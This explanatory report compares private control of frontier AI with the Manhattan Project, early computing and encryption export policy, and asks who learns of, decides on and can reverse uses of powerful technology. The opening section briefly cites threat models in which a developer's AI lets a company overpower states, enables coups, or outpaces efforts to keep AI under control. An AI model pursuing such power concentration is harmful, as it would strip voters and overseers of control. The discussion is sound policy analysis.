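# Private control of frontier AI and democratic power, compared with wartime technology races

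## What would it mean for AI to repeat a wartime technology race?

The United States government started and oversaw the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and kept control of nuclear technology inside the country after the war. The most capable AI of the 2020s comes from private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For this reason, Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a commentary named after the head of OpenAI and the physicist behind the bomb, treats the two undertakings as polar opposites. Officials in the 1940s also understood the science they were directing. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that the leading AI companies now understand their technology better than regulators do.

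The White House has linked its Genesis Mission, a federal AI initiative, to the Manhattan Project, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a programme on the same model. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project"), objects that the leading figures this time are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers or officials.

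Private ownership of such a technology may shift power away from democratic states. At the same time, governments may be slipping into the mobilisation, secrecy and haste of wartime as they react.

### What the companies are building

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using large amounts of data. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. A company that builds frontier models is a frontier developer.

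"Frontier" is a relative term, so a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including any later training that modifies the model. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million are classed as "large" and have heavier duties. A fixed threshold will become outdated, and the legislators wrote that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and might then need a further law.

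Counting operations makes sense as a legal test because compute helps determine how well a model performs. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Many company leaders rely on scaling laws, under which a model's performance improves at predictable rates as its size, training data and compute increase. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) adds that extra compute also helps after training, when a model works through a particular problem. Frontier AI therefore depends on buildings, electricity and chips, all of which have owners. According to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, three companies control over two-thirds of the world's supply of compute.

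### Why states treat AI as strategic

Some of the reasons are already practical. Segal notes that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude to support its operations in Iran. AI can also find weaknesses in important software faster than people can, so defenders need AI of their own to find and repair them in time.

The larger claims concern systems that do not yet exist, or whose arrival is disputed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would go far beyond that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how the step from one to the other might be short, because AI that helps with AI research produces better AI, which helps more, in a self-reinforcing cycle. They see early signs of this in how coding agents now help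 developers. A country that went through the cycle first might pull far ahead of its rivals. President Trump has described the stakes as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The military value of a lead is less clear. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if capability jumped suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual rise or interfere before it was complete. The new systems would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding the submarines and mobile launchers the other side would use to retaliate. Some analysts fear they could, but the political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. A government could still act on the fear without being certain, and it cannot easily check whether the fear is justified.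 Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles and aircraft, and tests of it are often inaccurate.

### A test for democratic control

Democratic control is the ability of voters, legislatures and courts to learn about the use of a power, decide on it and reverse it. For any capability, whoever owns it, we can therefore ask who learns that it exists and how soon, who decides on its use, and who can reverse that decision.

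This test is about procedure and loosely follows Sterre van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a 2025 study of whether nuclear weapons are compatible with democracy. Van Buuren's concern is whether citizens can control a decision, regardless of whether they choose well. They can do so by electing and removing representatives, by acting through parties, unions and other organisations, or by taking part directly, as in a referendum. At least one of these routes must give them real power, and all of them require citizens to have enough information to judge by.

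The nuclear arsenal illustrates the test and shows that public ownership does not guarantee passing it. Legislators approve the defence budget, so they know that the weapons exist and consent to keeping them. As van Buuren points out, this does not mean they consent to any particular use of them. In the United States, the president alone makes that decision, and if enemy missiles were in the air, he or she might have only minutes to make it and could not reverse it. By 1953, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl had called it a "plain statement of fact" that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy, in an essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) excerpts. *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, published by Foreign Policy in Focus, discusses a later essay in which Dahl argued that citizens had handed these decisions to a small group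 and that it was far from clear how they could recapture control.

A president is at least elected. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons lists further checks: impeachment, removal for incapacity under the 25th Amendment, and the possibility that officers refuse an unlawful order to launch. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. A company is the first to learn what its new frontier model can do, and it decides whether to release it. California's law makes some of this information available to others. Large developers must publish risk assessments when they release a model, and must send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the legislature exempted those internal summaries from the public records law, so officials learn more than voters do, and the company still decides whether to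 release the model.

Some developers have invited the public to help shape their systems. This can improve a model, but Seth Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that democratic inputs are different from democratic control, because whoever accepts the inputs has already set the agenda and decided which choices the public can influence. For example, a public consultation on how a model should answer political questions doesn't let the public decide whether to build it. The second question therefore has to cover the agenda as well as the final choice.

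Van Buuren also distinguishes two kinds of limits on democratic control of nuclear weapons. Some come from the nature of the weapons, above all the speed with which they destroy. Others, including much of the secrecy and the concentration of authority in one person, come from strategic assumptions that a state could change. The distinction applies to AI as well, because where democratic control is missing, a change of policy will help only if the limit is of the second kind.

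### The five wartime dynamics

War strains democratic control in ways that recur across technologies. This report uses five of these strains to test whether AI is repeating a wartime race.

1. Fear of a rival sets the pace. Leaders move as fast as they believe an enemy might be moving, often on thin evidence; in 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany could be building an atomic bomb.
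2. The state commands resources. A government directs money, industry and people to one technological aim, which is what state mobilisation means.
3. Secrecy narrows who decides. Officials keep the work from the enemy, and so also from most legislators, judges and voters.
4. Caution yields to speed. People who would normally test, object or wait lose the argument to people who say there is no time.
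5. Emergency powers outlast the emergency. Offices, budgets and legal authority that leaders justified by the danger stay in place after it has passed, or leaders come to treat the danger as permanent.

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes how the British blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre, an ingredient of explosives, and how German industry replaced it with ammonia from a new chemical process. The United States could not get access to that process and had to use another that consumed huge amounts of electricity, so President Wilson began a hydroelectric dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River. After the war, in 1921, the car maker Henry Ford bid for them. Congress turned the offer down, and public control of the region's power later grew under the Tennessee Valley Authority. A wartime measure can therefore persist without escaping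 democratic control. In this case, Congress knew what the state owned and decided what to do with it.

The fifth dynamic is harmful when nobody can make that choice. Nuclear war could break out at any moment, so there is always a case for leaving the launch decision to one person, and van Buuren describes the resulting emergency power as permanent. President Eisenhower made a related point about industry in his farewell speech, included in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. He said that the country had no armaments industry before the Second World War but now had a permanent one, whose influence reached every city and every federal office.

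The wartime pattern is a combination of dynamics in which fear of a foreign rival becomes the reason for the other four. Any one of them can occur outside a wartime race. Companies competing for customers hurry and guard trade secrets without military command, and governments spend heavily on roads and medical research in full public view. The pattern bears directly on the three questions about control, because secrecy affects who learns, state command affects who decides, and powers that outlast the emergency affect who can reverse decisions.

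### Two opposite dangers

In the speech where he warned against the "military-industrial complex", Eisenhower also warned that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. He saw an "equal and opposite danger" that public policy would become the captive of a scientific and technological elite.

Bullock and colleagues find the same two dangers in the politics of AGI. They borrow the idea of a narrow corridor from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that a society stays free only while the powers of state and society balance each other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls its citizens, or towards an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private actors with their own AGI. (Leviathan is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.) The absent Leviathan is the broader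 of the two ideas, since it includes both the spread of AGI to many groups and the rise of one dominant company.

One fear is that companies will outgrow the state. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* that police and armed forces might come to depend wholly on the leading developer's AI. Emil Michael, a US defence undersecretary, raised a milder version of this concern in March 2026, when he complained that the Pentagon had become dependent on one provider with policy preferences of its own (quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, 2026). Another fear is that the state will mobilise at democracy's expense. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country.

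Power could end up with company executives or with government officials, but the route can be the same. *AI-Enabled Coups* traces the risk to a handful of people having exclusive access to the strongest systems. The paper is from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Policies that reduce one danger tend to increase the other. If a government merged all Western AGI projects into one, the companies would stop racing each other, and none could become more powerful than the state on its own. But no competitor would be left with the expertise to expose malpractice, and the single project would be closer to the president than several separate ones would. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes a merger because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain the balance of these effects is.

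The opposite policy would keep several companies evenly matched so that none dominates. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts this policy too, because a tighter race leaves each developer less room to work on keeping its AI under control, and a government would struggle to balance the companies precisely. If the companies rushed more, the fourth wartime dynamic would return even if the state stayed out.

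A company might also hold the government back. Anthropic refused to accept a Pentagon contract without a promise that the military would not use its technology for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. People worried about a despotic state will welcome the refusal, but those worried about unelected executives will ask what gave a company the right to decide, even if they dislike the uses it was trying to prevent. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes both regulation that slows AI down and government control. It proposes that developers build ethical limits into the models themselves, though developers would still choose those limits. Cotra wants models to obey the law instead of the company, and accepts that a third party would have to verify that they do.

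## How did the atomic bomb project change who held power?

The atomic bomb project shifted power to the US executive branch, and eventually to the president personally. Companies built and ran the plants but owned none of them, and most members of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for.

### From a letter to an industry

The physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted the letter that Einstein signed in August 1939. They asked Roosevelt to stockpile uranium ore and speed up research on chain reactions, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist, but the effort stayed small for two years. The Navy's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000.

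British work was further along. In Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that can sustain an explosion, so an aircraft could carry it. A British committee recommended building the bomb and sent its findings to Washington, where Briggs locked them in a safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Americans were ignoring the findings.

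In October 1941 Roosevelt agreed to speed up atomic bomb research. According to the Department of Energy, which today runs the US weapons laboratories, broad policy was then set mainly by five people: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. None of the five was a member of Congress.

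The Army was brought in during 1942 for secrecy and its skill in construction, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Days before taking command that September, General Leslie Groves asked the head of the War Production Board for the right to claim scarce materials ahead of every other user. He got it by threatening to go to the president. Nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so the government paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it took the land of about 1,000 families, some of whom had two weeks to leave. Protests, legal appeals and a congressional inquiry in 1943 did not stop the government.

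Less than two years after Groves took over, the project employed nearly 130,000 people. By the end of 1945 it had cost $1.89 billion, roughly 0.7 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) shows that about 84 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium. Adding raw materials and plants for heavy water, a reserve option for the reactors, brings the share to just over 90 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's team designed the bombs, accounted for 4 per cent.

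Whoever owned the factories controlled the bomb. Physicists in several countries understood the basic science, but only a government at war was likely to build factories on this scale for a product with no customers.

### Public plants, private operators

The government owned the factories, their land and everything they produced, and hired companies to run them. The chemical company DuPont built and operated Hanford for a fee of one dollar, while the government repaid its costs, protected it against losses and kept the patents. Senators had accused DuPont in the 1930s of profiteering from the explosives it made in the First World War, so its directors did not want to earn money from another weapon. Other firms ran the Oak Ridge plants. Los Alamos came under the University of California after several physicists refused to join the Army.

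Under this arrangement, the companies had very little power even though they carried a great deal of responsibility. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the plant. A contractor could quit, but it could not take the reactors, sell plutonium to someone else or set conditions on how the Army used the bomb.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* kept this form of contract in peacetime. A firm could produce bomb material in a government plant if it accepted frequent inspections, filed reports, followed the government's security rules and asked permission before subcontracting. At least once a year, the president decided how much material should be made.

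### What Congress knew

At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other things, such as the Army engineers' budget. By 1944 this was no longer enough. In February, Stimson, Bush and Marshall met Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, and a few other House leaders, and in June Stimson and Bush briefed senior senators. They wanted the leaders to secure the money, hide it and discourage questions. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production".

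In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says seven or eight legislators knew the purpose. She searched the floor debate record and found no one who had asked about the clause. One senator learned of the secret meeting by telephone an hour before it began and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going.

Other members of Congress also knew something about the project. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson (1945), described closed sessions in which officials had told House subcommittees that a large, secret project needed funds. Two weeks before writing the memorandum, he had told one subcommittee that $1.2 billion had been spent so far, but had declined to answer several other questions. Members also heard rumours of waste from their constituents. The project was hard to hide because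 it had 120,000 workers and constant trouble recruiting more, and Patterson noted "a growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress.

The most persistent member was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid for his own trips to inspect military sites. He told Patterson it was his duty to find out what the War Department was buying, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also advised Stimson to consider a visit by two senators and two congressmen chosen for their discretion. Engel eventually saw Oak Ridge.

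Congress kept its formal power to refuse the money, but because the project was secret, almost none of its members could weigh the bomb against other uses of that money or object to the plan for using the bomb. The secrecy depended on congressional leaders, who agreed not to tell their colleagues about the project.

Harry Truman was outside this arrangement until he became president. As a senator, he led a committee on waste in war production. When the committee decided to visit Hanford, the War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to trust the department. Truman became vice president in January 1945 and president on 12 April, when Roosevelt died. He received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. Groves's memorandum from that briefing is among the documents for Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

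The Soviet government was better informed. Officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 thought they had stopped any serious espionage, but Aftergood explains in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) that they were mistaken. The Soviets already knew about the American programme when Truman mentioned a new weapon to Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, according to the National Constitution Center.

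### The race with Germany

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938, and in early 1942 Germany and the United States were at a similar stage. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research in Chicago, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence to support this. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his own and might have started earlier. The warning also helped his case for a faster American programme. At about the same time, the German authorities concluded that a bomb would take too much effort to affect the war, and they kept their project small.

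By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the Germans were making no progress toward a bomb. Its agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but in January 1944 he wrote that he could not accept this as final while any real doubt remained. No report from abroad could easily meet that standard.

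In February 1944 Stimson told House leaders that the country was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories and papers, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The Allies were certain of this by the spring of 1945.

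Work did not slow down, although one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos once he believed that the original reason for the project had gone. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", although Japan had no comparable project. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if nearly two billion dollars produced nothing. The prospect of democratic scrutiny after the war thus gave leaders a reason to finish the weapon before the war ended.

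The motives are hard to weigh separately because the people involved rarely had to choose between them. But the dates show that fear of Germany explains the decision to start the project much better than it explains the final year of work.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the state monopoly

After the war, Washington argued over whether the military or civilians should control the bomb, and almost nobody proposed private ownership. The Army helped draft the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, and Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it. Many of the project's scientists objected, and Congress came to think the bill gave the military too much power, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill for civilian control. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small,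 according to Atomic Archive. An amended version became law in August 1946.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members were chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants, materials and weapons, so the military no longer owned the bomb. The military kept some influence, because an officer had to head the commission's military division and a committee of officers could appeal against the commission's decisions through the service secretaries to the president.

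The U.S. Congress made the Commission the sole owner of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of every plant able to make enough of it for a weapon. Researchers could borrow small amounts. The government compensated existing owners and revoked patents on inventions useful only for bombs or for making fissile material. This fully nationalised an entire technology at once, which was practical because the state already had the factories.

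Congress also took back some of the power it had lost during the war. The Act set up a joint committee of both houses, which the Commission had to keep fully informed. Before the Commission could license any industrial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the social and economic effects, and Congress then had ninety days in session to consider the report. The legislators admitted that they could not yet judge those effects and expected to revise the law. Congress revised it in 1954 to let private companies own reactors, and in 1964 to let them own nuclear fuel. The Commission closed in 1975.

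### Information that is secret from birth

The rules on information have lasted longer. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the 1946 Act, all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing fissile material were "restricted data" unless the Commission decided that publishing them was safe. No official had to classify anything, and the definition contained no exception for people outside government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A court could impose the death penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended it.

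The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, tested the doctrine in 1979 when it planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article still contained restricted data, and in March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing it. American courts almost never allow this kind of order, called a prior restraint, which stops publication in advance. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar material. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

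No higher court ever ruled on whether a private citizen's own deductions can belong to the state in this way, so the doctrine remains law. Ideas about fissile material were much harder to control than the material itself, and the case shows the doctrine's weakness in practice, since the order held for only six months against people working from libraries.

Official secrecy also spread far beyond the bomb. Steven Shapin, a historian of science, traces today's American secrecy system to the atomic project and says it cost almost $17 billion in 2016. The journalist Tim Weiner, cited by Edmondson, similarly sees the hidden appropriation of 1944 as the first of the "black budgets" that later paid for secret Cold War programmes.

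### One person's decision

*Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb) dates the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had written the order for the atomic attacks, and Stimson had approved it on 25 July. Truman gave no written approval, and Groves later described Truman's part as "noninterference". On 10 August, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week, and Marshall replied that nobody was to release it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

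The Act of 1946 gave Truman a way to enforce this. It left the weapons with the civilian Commission unless the president ordered a transfer, so the armed forces could not use them without such an order. The armed forces repeatedly asked for custody. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal requested the whole stockpile, arguing that divided control would cause delay and confusion in a surprise attack. Wellerstein (2025), drawing on the diary of the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, reports that Truman told the officers at the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later, Truman told his cabinet that he had decided against the request.

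In September 1948 a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, put in writing the rule that the president decides whether to use atomic weapons. The paper was top secret, and Congress had not voted on it. In 1950 the White House told reporters that only the president could authorise the bomb "by law", but there was no such law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered who held the weapons, but not who could order their use.

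Truman's motive was restraint, but his rule concentrated authority in the president and gave no one else the power to block his decision. Under Eisenhower, the armed forces took possession of most of the weapons, which largely removed physical possession as a barrier to their use, while the president kept his authority. The Soviet Union gave this authority to a committee, the Politburo, so van Buuren is right to treat the American arrangement as a choice.

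### How Britain lost its share

Britain also had a claim on the bomb. In 1941 its project was larger and more advanced than the American one, and British leaders turned down an American offer to combine the two. Britain soon lacked the resources to go on alone, and in January 1943 Conant cut off most of the information it had been receiving. Cooperation resumed that August under the Quebec Agreement, in which each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain later gave its formal consent to the bombing of Japan. In a further note in 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that the partnership would continue after the war.

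Both documents were secret, and the legislators who wrote the 1946 Act did not know about them. The Act barred the Commission from giving fissile material to any foreign government and from exchanging information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. It made no exception for a wartime partner. The leading members of the joint committee learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947, and were appalled to find that a foreign government had held a veto over an American weapon.

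The President and the Bomb describes how Britain's veto weakened. By early 1946 negotiators had reduced consent to "prior consultation", and in 1948 a new arrangement cancelled the Quebec Agreement altogether. By 1950 Truman said only that he wished to keep the British prime minister informed. Talks on a fuller partnership also failed that year. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, links the failure to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team at Los Alamos who had spied for the Soviet Union.

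Exclusion from American atomic research led Britain to build its own bomb, which it tested off Australia in October 1952. Prime Minister Clement Attlee had approved the project in January 1947 with a small committee of ministers, without consulting the full cabinet. Parliament learned of it in May 1948 from a brief answer to a question. Although Britain was a democracy at peace, it kept the project about as secret as its ally, the United States, had kept the first one during the war.

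### The project against the five wartime dynamics

1. Fear of a rival set the pace in 1942 and 1943. It was weaker by mid-1944, and it cannot account for the last months of work, when Germany was beaten and Japan had no bomb programme to speak of.
2. The state commanded resources almost completely, from land and scarce metals to the labour of whole new towns. Private companies supplied skills that it lacked, on terms that left it the owner.
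3. Secrecy narrowed the circle of decision to a handful of officials and a few cooperative legislators. This is the dynamic with the greatest cost to democratic control, and the spies show that it bought less security than its defenders believed.
4. Caution often yielded to speed, though not always. In 1942 the physicists stopped to calculate whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton said that a chance above about three in a million would have ended the project. Later objections counted for less. Oppenheimer suggested remaking the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb into several more efficient bombs, but Groves wanted no delay, Wellerstein notes. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the weapon before Japan had heard the terms of surrender and refused them. The petition went through Groves's office and never reached the president.
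5. Emergency powers outlasted the emergency, in altered form. Congress put the plants under civilians and later loosened the monopoly by ordinary legislation, so on ownership the democratic process worked. Born-secret information and the president's sole authority have survived every revision since.

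## How did computing pass from the state to private firms?

The US government paid for most of early computing, as it had paid for the atomic bomb, but it never owned the industry it funded. Companies built their own factories and sold to anyone who would buy. By 1967 civilian customers were buying more computer chips than the government. In the 1990s officials tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed.

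### Computers for the armed forces

The Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, which began work at the University of Pennsylvania in late 1945 with a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The Navy was about to lose its wartime codebreaking engineers to demobilisation. In January 1946 two of them set up a company in Minnesota with business partners, and the Navy moved its computing laboratory there and supplied the contracts. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, describes this as privatising the codebreaking organisation. Remington Rand, one of the first commercial computer makers, bought the company in 1952.

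The government provided roughly three-quarters of the computing field's funding in the 1950s. As late as 1961, an Army laboratory could also list every electronic stored-program computer in use in the country.

The largest project, SAGE, began with the fear of Soviet bombers. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lobbied the Air Force for better air defences. The Navy was then planning to cut most of the funding for Whirlwind, an MIT computer that had started as part of a flight simulator and whose estimated cost had more than tripled. Valley realised that Whirlwind was fast enough to track aircraft in flight, and the Air Force took over most of the bill. The resulting SAGE network had 23 centres, where computers combined reports from radars on land, ships and aircraft and displayed them on screens.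 It cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. By the time the last centre opened in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, but the centres stayed in operation into the 1980s.

IBM earned more than $500 million building 56 computers for SAGE. According to Noble, in *IBM Research Center*, Air Force contracts, mostly for SAGE, brought in over half of IBM's electronic data-processing revenue in the 1950s. The company also learned how to build large systems that respond immediately, and in 1964 it marketed an airline reservation system, SABRE, that drew heavily on SAGE. Other firms benefited too. MIT licensed Whirlwind's new magnetic memory widely. The non-profit organisation that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and it made no attempt to stop the 6,000 who had already left for other employers.

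IBM could sell what it learned from SAGE to an airline, whereas DuPont had run a plutonium plant without being able to sell any plutonium. By the early 1960s, the computer industry no longer needed government orders to survive.

### The first customer for chips

Integrated circuits, or chips, put many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor material. The Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for research into smaller electronics in the 1950s, but Jack Kilby demonstrated the first chip at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government funding. The company did, however, intend to sell to the military.

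Private customers were doubtful about chips, and IBM, the largest of them, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. Then in 1962 NASA chose chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. Fairchild, a Californian manufacturer, shipped about 100,000 chips for Apollo in 1964 alone, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). The yearly figures below come from Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a paper on the government's role in the industry. The figures for the first three years are partly estimates.

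| Year | Government share of US chip shipments | Shipments to the federal government ($ million) | Shipments to all other buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

Government purchases rose each year and grew almost thirtyfold over these six years, but the government's share fell by nearly two-thirds, so its suppliers depended on it less.

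Early government orders helped computing pass to private firms. Chip makers spoil much of their output at first but improve with practice, so the cost per chip falls steeply as they produce more. Military and space agencies financed this practice by paying high prices for the first chips, which made later ones affordable for civilian buyers. The government also wanted more than one supplier for each device, which spread know-how among companies. It usually left the factories in private ownership. When the Army set out to expand transistor production in 1956, it paid for engineering and design, while the twelve firms involved paid for their own buildings and equipment.

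Military work later became unattractive to chip firms. The armed forces wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, imposed their own reliability tests, and expected a firm to keep supplying the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service. In 1979 the Pentagon started a programme for very fast military chips to regain its lead. The budget grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the chips. Contractors wanted to sell the technology commercially, but the Pentagon wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union. Intel refused to take part, partly because of the possible security restrictions.

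Intel could refuse because it had other customers. Bell Laboratories had protected itself in a similar way in 1948. It had invented the transistor with its own money, and it told the military only a week before the public because it feared officials would classify the invention. In both cases, secrecy rules had little effect on a company that had not taken government money.

### ARPA and the universities

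The Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Its computing office, which opened in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, had a budget of $15 million in 1965, far more than comparable agencies had. The money went mostly to a few universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Project MAC at MIT received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 to develop computers that many people could use at once, and $1 million of its funding went to the university's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. From 1966 the office concentrated on connecting computers. Its network, the ARPANET, linked its first machines in 1969 and later grew into the internet.

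Very few people made these choices, because a programme manager with an idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of the agency. Licklider justified Project MAC to the military as research on command and control, although his own aim was to change how everyone used computers. The National Research Council records some concern at the time that military needs were setting the direction of computer science.

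ARPA's computing research was much less secret than the Manhattan Project. The agency spread its results through conferences and through students who took them elsewhere. It also encouraged companies to turn them into products, because the Pentagon expected to benefit from a strong commercial industry. Computing therefore passed into private hands partly as a matter of policy, but officials had not planned for what would happen when the industry's interests differed from theirs.

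### The dispute over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, advanced methods belonged almost entirely to armies and intelligence services. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was the leading body in the United States. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two people who had never met communicate secretly, and a team at MIT soon produced a practical version.

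The NSA first tried to restrain encryption researchers. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), a thesis that compares the politics of several strategic technologies, describes how the agency tried to block two patent applications in 1978 and gave way after public protests. The next year the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, proposed that encryption research be secret from the start, like data on atomic weapons. Academics agreed only to a voluntary scheme for showing the agency their papers.

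Companies were easier for the NSA to influence. When IBM offered a design for a national encryption standard in the 1970s, the NSA insisted on a key less than half as long. A key is a secret number, and each extra binary digit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Campaigners later broke the standard with a machine that cost under $250,000.

Export controls gave the government more leverage. Brookings' *A Brief History of U.S. Encryption Policy* traces them to Cold War laws meant to limit the spread of sensitive technology. The controls outlasted the Soviet Union. The State Department treated encryption products as munitions and in the early 1990s rarely allowed firms to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. Some companies made a weak version for foreigners and a strong one for Americans. Others could not afford two versions and sold the weak one to everybody, which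 reduced security for Americans too.

The export rules led to odd results. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked whether he could send a textbook on encryption abroad. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the dispute, reports that he could send the printed book but not a disk containing the same computer code. The Justice Department investigated a programmer, Philip Zimmermann, for three years because foreigners had obtained his free encryption program through the internet.

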